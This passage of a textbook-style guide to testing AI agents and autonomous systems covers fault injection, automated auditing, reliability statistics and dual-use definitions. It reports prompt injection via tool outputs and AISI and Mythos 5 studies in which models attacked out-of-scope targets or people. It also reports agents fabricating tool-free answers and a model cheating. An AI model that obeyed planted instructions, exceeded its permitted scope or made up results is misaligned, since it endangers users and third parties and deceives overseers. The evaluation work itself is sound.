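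*Adaptive stress testing* uses a search program to look for failures. Engineers first used it on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. At each step of a simulated journey, the program chooses the disturbances, such as how a pedestrian moves or how far off a sensor reading is. It tries to make the system fail, but it also prefers disturbances that are likely to happen. Its objective is to find the disturbances *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ that maximise

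*p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *s*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Here *s*₁ is the situation at step 1, and *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) is the probability of the first disturbance in that situation. The product is the probability of the whole sequence, so the search is for the most likely way to fail.

Suppose the program finds two ways to make a car hit a pedestrian. In the first, a single sensor reading is wildly wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. In the second, the pedestrian speeds up, a reading is slightly off, and the pedestrian then hesitates in the road. Each of these three events has a probability of 1 in 20 given what came before, so the probability of all three is 1 in 8,000. If everything else in the two runs is equally likely, the second crash is 125 times as likely as the first. Engineers should fix the second one first, even though no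 single event in it looks alarming.

The program learns from a score. At each step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which turns the product of probabilities into a sum and lowers the score more for rarer disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a large penalty, which is greater the further the run was from a failure, measured for example by the metres between the car and the pedestrian. A near miss therefore scores better than an uneventful trip, so the program can work towards a crash over many attempts without access to the driving software's inner workings.

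The results depend on the probabilities engineers enter. If engineers underestimate how often pedestrians hesitate, the program will favour other scenarios over the crashes that matter. Engineers must also define failure carefully, or the program may report pedestrians walking into a parked car. Finding the most likely failure doesn't measure the total risk, since a thousand slightly less likely failures could add up to more. Engineers can run the search again after excluding the failures they already know, but it will never find one that the simulator can't represent, such as a traffic jam of automated cars when the simulator includes only one.

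### Faults in an agent's tools

It's much harder to put a probability on what a customer might type or what a web page might contain, so testers of agents more often choose the faults themselves and inject them. They place a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most messages through unchanged and delays, blocks or alters the rest. For the supplier, a failed tool could be a stock check that never returns a result, and stale data could be last year's safety data sheet, delivered with no error message. A tester can create contradictory instructions by uploading an order list whose delivery address differs from the one the customer typed.

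*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a workbench that changes one tool's response and holds the others constant. If the agent then behaves differently, the injected fault is the likely reason. In its example, an agent is asked to summarise an invoice, and the altered response contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's data to an outside address. The developer adds a protection and runs the identical fault again to see whether the protection works. Hidden instructions deserve their own tests because they can be very effective. *AgentCheck* cites a 2026 benchmark, MCPTox, in which instructions planted in tool descriptions succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time against the most susceptible agent.

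Testers also have to choose how often faults occur. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven types of fault, including partial responses, stale context and contradictory evidence, and varies the chance of a fault at each eligible tool step from 0 to 50 per cent. Because the chance applies to each step, longer tasks tend to have more faults. At 10 per cent, a task with three steps has a 27 per cent chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten steps has a 65 per cent chance. A drop in performance on long tasks may therefore come from the number of faults rather than a weakness in the agent. The experiment uses the same set of random seeds for every method it compares, so that chance doesn't favour any of them.

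The most detailed of these experiments is by Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To get a realistic mix of faults, the researchers collected problem reports and proposed code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects and had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 by hand, and agreement was high. The resulting mix covers six faults:

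- a small error in otherwise valid output;
- a plausible but wrong answer;
- output in the wrong format;
- an explicit error message;
- a delayed response;
- no response at all.

Explicit errors made up 71 per cent of the mix of faults. A fault could occur once, come and go, or persist, and 91 per cent persisted. People are more likely to report a problem that won't go away, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test and don't claim it matches the rate of faults in daily use.

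The researchers gave 25 tasks to agents built with three software frameworks and two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Each combination of task, framework and model size ran three times with no injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with an injector that introduced faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another language model scored the results.

With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But the agents still finished most of their runs. Completion rates ranged from 95 to 100 per cent when the injector changed nothing, and from 88 to 97 per cent with faults. An operator who tracked only completion rates would have seen a small dip and missed the much larger drop in quality. Some of that drop was probably unavoidable, since an agent can't complete a task if its only source of data is permanently broken.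 It can still admit this, so the tester needs separate scores for recognition and fallback.

The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It finished 91.1 per cent of runs with faults, compared with 95.6 per cent for the smaller one, a difference that could be due to chance. Iannillo and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the framework's handling of errors matters more than model size. They tested only two models from one family, and both are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so a current agent might do better. Still, a deployer shouldn't assume that upgrading to a larger model will fix its problems with unreliable tools.

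In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer that didn't rest on evidence from a tool, and in 17 of those it had called no tool at all. Such answers were nearly as common when the injector changed nothing, occurring in 21 runs, so faults were not the main cause. An agent that makes up stock levels will look robust when the stock database fails, so the tester should check the log to confirm that the agent encountered the fault. When Iannillo and colleagues left out the runs in which no fault occurred, the fall in the task-completion score grew from 60 to 67 per cent.

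Faults that raise no error may be the worst ones. *AgentCheck* tested five agent configurations and found that their main weakness was bad data that arrived without an error, rather than crashes. It also cites Roig's 2025 analysis of agent transcripts, which describes agents being over-helpful when uncertain and acting too early. A timeout gives the agent an error to report, but an old data sheet looks just like a current one. The supplier would do better to have ordinary software compare the sheet's date with that of the latest version before the agent reads it.

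Faults can also occur in the hardware that runs the model. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment that flips two bits in one randomly chosen model parameter and changes nothing else. Its 6,814 runs cover 218 tasks, with 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty runs per task. Clean runs are worth including in any similar test, because without them the tester could mistake an agent's ordinary variation for an effect of the fault.

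### Automated auditing

Fault injection covers only the faults that someone thought to inject. A language model can help by inventing whole situations and adapting them as the test runs. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, a tool from Anthropic that does this with three models. The *auditor* creates the scenario, the *target* is the model under test, and the *judge* grades the transcript.

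A tester starts with a short description called a seed instruction. The supplier might write "see whether the agent will order a restricted chemical if the customer claims that a manager has already approved it". The auditor then plays the customer and makes up the result of every tool the target uses, so no real order can go out. If the target refuses, the auditor can try another approach or roll the conversation back to an earlier point. The judge then grades the extent to which the target showed the behaviour being tested.

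Petri 2.0 came with 181 seed instructions, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). The study removed unsuitable ones, leaving 149, and ran a random 50 of these to save money, with up to 30 auditor turns per audit. For coding agents, it used the 12 most suitable seeds and added 12 reworded versions so that the results would depend less on exact phrasing.

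Testers first used Petri to explore, and some now use it to measure how often a behaviour occurs, which needs different settings. An auditor that can roll back until something goes wrong is good at showing that a behaviour is possible, but it will inflate any estimate of how common the behaviour is. The realism study switched off rollbacks to simplify measurement. *Audit tools of the trade* also warns that the behaviour an auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives. Anyone who reports a rate should therefore say which model acted as auditor, what material it had, and how many turns it could take.

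The judge can also be wrong, so people need to read some of the transcripts, including ones it passed, because a harmful action in turn 25 is easy to miss.

### The September 2026 simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an internal version of Petri in a study published on 28 September 2026. Models had recently attacked real open-source projects while taking security tests. AISI wanted to know how often they would do so again in an environment where they couldn't reach anyone.

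*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using 100 scenarios written by a language model. In each one, the target model had a difficult security challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The instructions listed which computers the target was allowed to attack. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns, and other models simulated all the tools. The researchers switched off OpenAI's filters that block harmful cyber activity because they were studying the model rather than the finished product.

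The harmful action was an attack on outside software unrelated to the exercise. GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer scenarios.

These figures don't mean that Astra would do this in 29 per cent of ordinary security work. The model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on what was likely to produce the behaviour, and OpenAI's filters would probably have stopped much of it. Some of Astra's behaviour may also have been a response to signs that the environment was simulated. But some runs ended only because time ran out, so longer runs could have produced higher rates.

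OpenAI reported the opposite ranking when it launched the model. In its test, based on an earlier attack by its agents on the company Hugging Face, Sol went beyond its limits in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Both results could be accurate, because OpenAI built its test around one incident, while AISI generated 100 scenarios from several. A model could improve on the kind of case its developer studied and do worse on related ones. A deployer that had read only one of these results would have been wrong about which model did better on the other test.

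AISI also tested a clearer instruction in the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" cut the number of runs with out-of-scope attacks from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Any operator can add this sentence, but it didn't prevent every attack, so operators should also block the network connection.

In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No person was there to answer, so the software sent its standard reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. Such replies are common in software that runs agents unattended. Testers should therefore include cases where nobody answers and cases where the answer is no, and give credit for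 asking only if the agent then waits.

Questioning a model is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident from July 2026 in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's tests. They simulated the moment before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 went ahead in every run, but when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

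Six of the seven models in that experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and did depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. Even so, asking an agent whether it understands a limit doesn't establish that it will respect the limit. The tester has to give it a difficult task and see what it does when the limit gets in the way.

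Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios on eight recent models and found the same kind of attack in models other than Mythos 5. Both studies began with a failure that had already happened. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide but calls detecting entirely new failures an urgent and open problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

A handover can also fail when people are available to respond but too many systems need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and people posted videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

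*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that a car may sometimes request confirmation before it proceeds. On the day of a large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for a reply, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

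A backlog of cars waiting for help can build up quickly. Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 40 a minute. Normally 10 requests arrive each minute, and no car waits. If an outage raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to request help will wait in the road for seven and a half minutes.

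A test with one car would have missed this, because a single car at a dark junction would have got its answer in seconds. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each vehicle as independent. A suitable test would put the whole fleet in a simulated blackout, limit the number of people who can respond, and measure the longest wait as well as the average.

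During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. Waymo reported how many junctions the cars crossed, but not how many requests came in or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement needs to be.

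The update should shorten the queue, but it does so partly by removing a check that Waymo had added for safety. Waymo's testers therefore have to show that cars proceeding without confirmation still behave safely at a junction where the traffic lights are out, including when a police officer is directing traffic by hand.

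## How many tests are enough

Suppose Waymo simulates 300 junctions with dark traffic lights, and its cars cross every one safely without asking for confirmation. On the day of the San Francisco outage, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 such junctions. To judge whether 300 tests are enough, Waymo has to know how high the failure rate could be when none of them failed.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the unknown chance of failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a clean result would be. By convention, testers rule out any value of *p* that would make the result less than 5 per cent likely, so the highest value they can't rule out satisfies

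(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. That would mean 70 failures in 7,000 crossings, or 100 failures a day for a chatbot with 10,000 uses a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and even then the chatbot could fail once a day.

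The true failure rate may be much lower than this upper bound, or even zero. The "95 per cent" describes the test. A system that fails at least 1 per cent of the time has at most a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this particular system fails less than 1 per cent of the time, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

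Some engineers use fewer runs. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The formula above gives 22, so the lower number is presumably based on other knowledge about the product. Engineers know much less about how a language model fails than about how a bearing wears out.

### Failures, fixes and early stopping

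If some of the runs fail, the tester needs many more to show the same rate.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds a similar effect in its analysis of road tests for automated vehicles, where one more failure significantly increases the number of runs needed.

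Engineers usually fix the failures they find, but they can't then delete a fixed failure from the count and continue, because the earlier runs tested a different version of the system and the fix may have broken something else. The safest course is to restart the count from zero.

The tester also has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose a team plans to pass a system if it completes 300 runs without a failure. If exactly one run fails, the team will continue to 473 runs and pass the system if no more fail. Either rule alone would give a system with a 1 per cent failure rate about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but using both raises that chance to about 7.5 per cent.

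In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a bound on the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Developers can check the bound after every run. The researchers imagine a gambler who bets, session after session, that new kinds of failure have become rarer than some limit. The gambler wins a little when a session brings nothing new and loses more when it does. While new kinds are still more common than the limit, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever turning one euro into 20. Once the stake has grown that much, the developer can stop testing.

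The researchers tried this on records of real coding agents, which they had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that fewer than one session in ten would contain a new kind of failure, which is a loose limit for so much work. Using an automated judge for most of the labelling cut the number of carefully checked labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. This is worthwhile only if sessions are cheap compared with expert time.

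### Repeated runs of the same scenario

All of these numbers hold only if the runs are independent. Suppose the laboratory supplier writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times without a failure. If the agent's behaviour depended only on chance, these would count as 3,000 independent runs, and the upper bound would be 0.1 per cent. But if each scenario either always works or always fails, repeating it adds no information, so the supplier has only 30 observations and the upper bound is about 10 per cent.

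Most systems fall in between. A rough correction is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 to 1. With *r* = 0.1, the supplier's 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.1 per cent.

When a test produces a mixture of passes and failures, the tester can measure the correlation from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the *clustered standard error*, where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score on question *i*, *s̄* is the average score and *n* is the number of questions:

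SE<sub>clustered</sub> = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>*j*</sub> − *s̄*) ].

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers every pair of different questions in the same group, counted in both orders. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones.

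When there are no failures, every term in this formula is zero, so the calculated error is also zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this type of error bar when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. A tester who finds no failures can take the correlation from an earlier test that had failures. If there isn't one, the cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of runs.

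Repeats are still useful for measuring how reliably the system handles a known scenario. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the tester chose. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate such sources of variance. NIST, which published the report, notes that evaluators may not make clear whether they are estimating accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on the wider population it represents. An operator who wants to know what will happen after release needs the estimate for the wider population.

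### Importance sampling

Testers can save runs through *importance sampling*, which means making rare failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate. Suppose a recalled product comes up in 1 of every 1,000 conversations with the supplier's agent. The tester makes it come up in half of 1,000 test conversations, and the agent fails in 10 of those 500. Recalls are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is (10/500)/1,000, or 1 in 50,000. With ordinary random testing, the supplier would need 50,000 conversations to expect one such failure.

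But this estimate covers only failures that involve recalls. The other 500 conversations had no failures, but by the rule of three, the failure rate for conversations of that kind could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, 300 times the estimate for recalls. The tester also has to know how common recalls really are.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the method to a model's replies. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it can refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, draw *k* replies from the altered version, and calculate

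estimated risk = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability of that reply from the original model, and *q* is its probability from the altered one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repeated sampling to produce matching estimates. It could measure a risk of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

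The altered model must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original could. If it rarely produces one of the kinds that the original is more likely to produce, a small sample will probably give too low an estimate. The tester also needs access to the model's internals, which deployers who use it over the internet usually don't have. The result applies only to the exact request tested, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

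*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related approach that breaks a rare event into stages. If each of four stages has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the previous one, the tester can measure four common events instead of one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

### Forecasting the worst request

Some events are too rare for either approach. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing can still occur with noticeable frequency once the public uses a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such behaviour from near misses:

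1. Draw some test requests, say 1,000, from the same source as the requests expected in use.
2. For each one, estimate the probability *p* that the model produces the harmful behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line, extend it to the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

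The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Suppose 1 request in 100 has a probability of at least 0.06 per cent, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1.1 per cent. These probabilities convert to scores of about −2 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in rarity. Extending this trend to the worst of 100,000 requests gives a score of −0.5, or a probability of 19 per cent, which is far higher than that of any of the 1,000 test requests.

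Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to produce the unwanted behaviour. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten, although mostly where the forecast and true probabilities were both tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't test what happens when the requests in use differ from the test requests.

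Later results are mixed. Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with extreme value theory and report accurate predictions of the average and worst risk on new requests. But in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real users' prompts marked as toxic and found that it underestimated the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models.

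They trace the problem to two assumptions: that the highest scores continue along a straight line, and that the test set includes the kinds of request that turn out worst. In one of their experiments, the most dangerous kind made up 0.32 per cent of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. The forecast's errors also depend on the model, so a forecast that was too high last time doesn't provide a safety margin for the next one.

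Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. The training greatly reduced forecasting error in their experiments, but they tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it requires risk scores for as many inputs as a deployment would have. For now, a forecast of high risk is a good reason to delay release, but a forecast of low risk is weak evidence of safety.

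### Inputs outside the sample

Each bound in this section applies only to inputs from the source the tester sampled. If the hospital tests its X-ray model on 30,000 adults, the rule of three gives no bound on how often the model fails on children.

Let *u* be the share of inputs in use that are of a kind missing from the tests, and let *b* be the upper bound on the failure rate for the rest. In the worst case, the system fails on every unfamiliar input, and the overall failure rate can be as high as

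(1 − *u*) × *b* + *u*.

With 30,000 runs without a failure, *b* is 0.01 per cent. If 1 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, the overall bound is about 1.01 per cent. Another million tests on familiar inputs would barely change that bound, so the hospital would do better to find out how many children it X-rays.

Tests chosen for good coverage have a similar problem. The supplier's 151 combinations don't occur in the proportions of real use, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calculates how many randomly drawn cases an operator needs, but notes that existing test cases often don't follow the specified distribution. If the tester knows the proportions in both the tests and real use, Li and colleagues' method can correct for the difference by weighting, as in importance sampling. Weighting can't correct for kinds of input that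 the tester never included. Li and colleagues also explain that past runs would provide no information about future ones if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily between runs. An attacker who searches for a weakness can cause such a change.

### Safety margins and limited release

An operator can respond by basing the argument for safety on how the system works, so that it doesn't depend on having sampled the right inputs. For example, ordinary software enforces the supplier's €5,000 limit on orders. Engineers also add margins, such as building a bridge to carry several times its expected load.

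This works well for simple protections outside the model but badly for the model itself, because nobody can yet derive the model's behaviour from its parameters. A margin also works only if performance declines gradually, so that a system that passes a test in heavy rain will also cope with light rain. Angell and colleagues' results with reworded requests suggest that this isn't reliably true of language models. Even a simple protection may have a gap, like the approval that covered a whole conversation instead of one chemical.

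The alternative is to limit use at first and expand it as clean runs accumulate. Suppose the chatbot with 300 clean tests starts with 100 uses a day instead of 10,000. At a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, it would fail about once a day at worst. After 30 clean days, the 3,000 additional runs lower the bound to about 0.1 per cent, and the operator can allow 1,000 uses a day. After another 27 clean days, the bound is about 0.01 per cent, and the operator can open the chatbot to everyone, still with about one failure a day at worst.

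This requires early users to resemble later ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from OpenAI on how well past use predicts future use. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the rate of bad behaviour in these replies with the rate after release. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking (1.7 cases forecast per 100,000, compared with 35.2 observed). Most of that error came from an imperfect copy of the software around the model. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked mattered much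 less.

The results support gradual release for common failures, at least over a few months, but give weaker support for rare ones. The study set its threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent, which would be 30 cases a day in a million daily conversations. It also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. On average across all categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one, though they were better where rates changed substantially. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming.

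An outside tester without access to such records can use public conversations. OpenAI found that 95 per cent of predictions based on one public collection were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is enough to tell a common problem from a rare one.

Learning in use is acceptable only if someone will notice a failure, the operator can stop the system, and the harm from the first few failures is bearable. It can't justify releasing a system whose first serious failure might kill someone, or an open-weight model that nobody can recall. In those cases the operator should release the system only with a protection that works whatever the model does.

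### Setting a test budget

The number of tests should depend on the harm a failure would cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before they analyse the risk. The order matters because a team that already has 300 clean runs will be tempted to decide that a 1 per cent failure rate is acceptable.

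1. Describe one failure and its harm, and decide how many a year would be tolerable.
2. Estimate how often the situation will arise each year. Divide the tolerable number of failures by this to get a tolerable rate.
3. Divide 3 by that rate to get the number of clean runs. To allow for one failure, use 4.7.
4. Increase the number if several runs will share a scenario.
5. Work out the cost, including the expert who checks the answers.
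6. If the cost is too high, add a protection, reduce exposure or remove the task. Don't raise the tolerable rate.
7. Reserve some hours for open-ended exploration, and don't count those runs towards the bound.

For the supplier, with invented figures, the first three steps might give this:

| Failure | Tolerable number | Situations a year | Tolerable rate | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order | 500 a year | 50,000 orders | 1 in 100 | 300 |
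| Wrong concentration | 50 a year | 50,000 orders | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Improvised first aid | 1 in 50 years | 20 reported spills | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Restricted chemical sent without approval | 1 in 50 years | 2,000 orders | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The supplier can run enough tests for the first two rows because software can compare each order with what the customer asked for. If the supplier runs each scenario five times and expects a correlation of 0.5 between those runs, it needs 9,000 runs from 1,800 scenarios for the second row.

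The first-aid row needs as many clean runs as the second row but takes far longer to check, because a chemist has to read every reply. At ten minutes each, 3,000 replies would take 500 hours. The supplier decides to show an emergency number beside every conversation, so that a customer can get help even if the agent fails to recognise a spill. It then has the chemist check 300 spill conversations, which takes 50 hours, knowing that this many can't rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent.

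For restricted chemicals, 300,000 runs are not feasible, so the supplier changes the order system to require a separate approval for each item and tests that rule as it would test ordinary software. Next to each figure in the budget, it records where the test conversations came from. When it later opens the agent to customers who write in Polish, it can see which tests contained no Polish and have to be run again.

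## Deciding whether a system is dual-use

A test budget like the supplier's is for finding failures, but a system can also do harm by working well for someone who misuses it. An operator should decide how realistic that danger is before paying to test for it. Asking whether the system is "dual-use" is little help at first, because export officials, biologists and AI policymakers define the term differently.

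### Three official meanings

Export control has the widest definition of dual-use. EU Regulation 2021/821, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, covers items, software and technology "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", including anything that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In practice, exporters compare a product's specification with a list and apply for a licence if it matches. According to the European Parliament, the list implements international agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its categories range from nuclear materials and electronics to lasers and aerospace. An unlisted product can also need a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021) points out that the controls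 also cover many harmless transfers, such as software for self-driving cars.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added AI models to the country's own export lists. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the trained parameters of the most advanced models, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Its export bureau, BIS, promised a formal notice and a replacement later. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the bureau hadn't specifically addressed the controls on model parameters. Another law firm, Pillsbury, later wrote that companies were making their own risk-based decisions about how to comply. Anyone planning to export such a model should check whether the formal notice has appeared.

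In biology, "dual-use research of concern" means legitimate experiments whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm, such as work that makes a pathogen spread more easily. Reviewers examine the planned experiment and can ask for changes before it starts. American policy is unsettled here too, because an executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace rules that were only a year old.

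The definition written for AI comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces it. A "dual-use foundation model" is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

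President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the definition no longer has legal force. It still contains a good rule for assessors: a model with dangerous capabilities meets the definition even if the developer has added safeguards, such as making it refuse harmful requests.

| Meaning | What people examine | Example it catches | Example it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | An item leaving the territory | A listed chemical shipped to a laboratory abroad | The same chemical sold to a poisoner in the same city |
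| Life-science oversight | A planned experiment | Work that makes a virus more transmissible | Software that designs toxic molecules |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A large general-purpose model | A language model that could coach an amateur in making a weapon | A small model that only handles chemistry |

An operator that wants to know whether its system could do harm needs a broader test than any of these, namely whether the system could materially help someone cause serious harm. The words "materially" and "serious" matter because almost every tool has some bad use.

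### The drug-discovery model

The small chemistry model in the table is a real case. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, used their own molecule generator to search for toxic compounds. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including both known chemical weapons and new compounds. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the work began as a thought experiment and turned into a computational proof.

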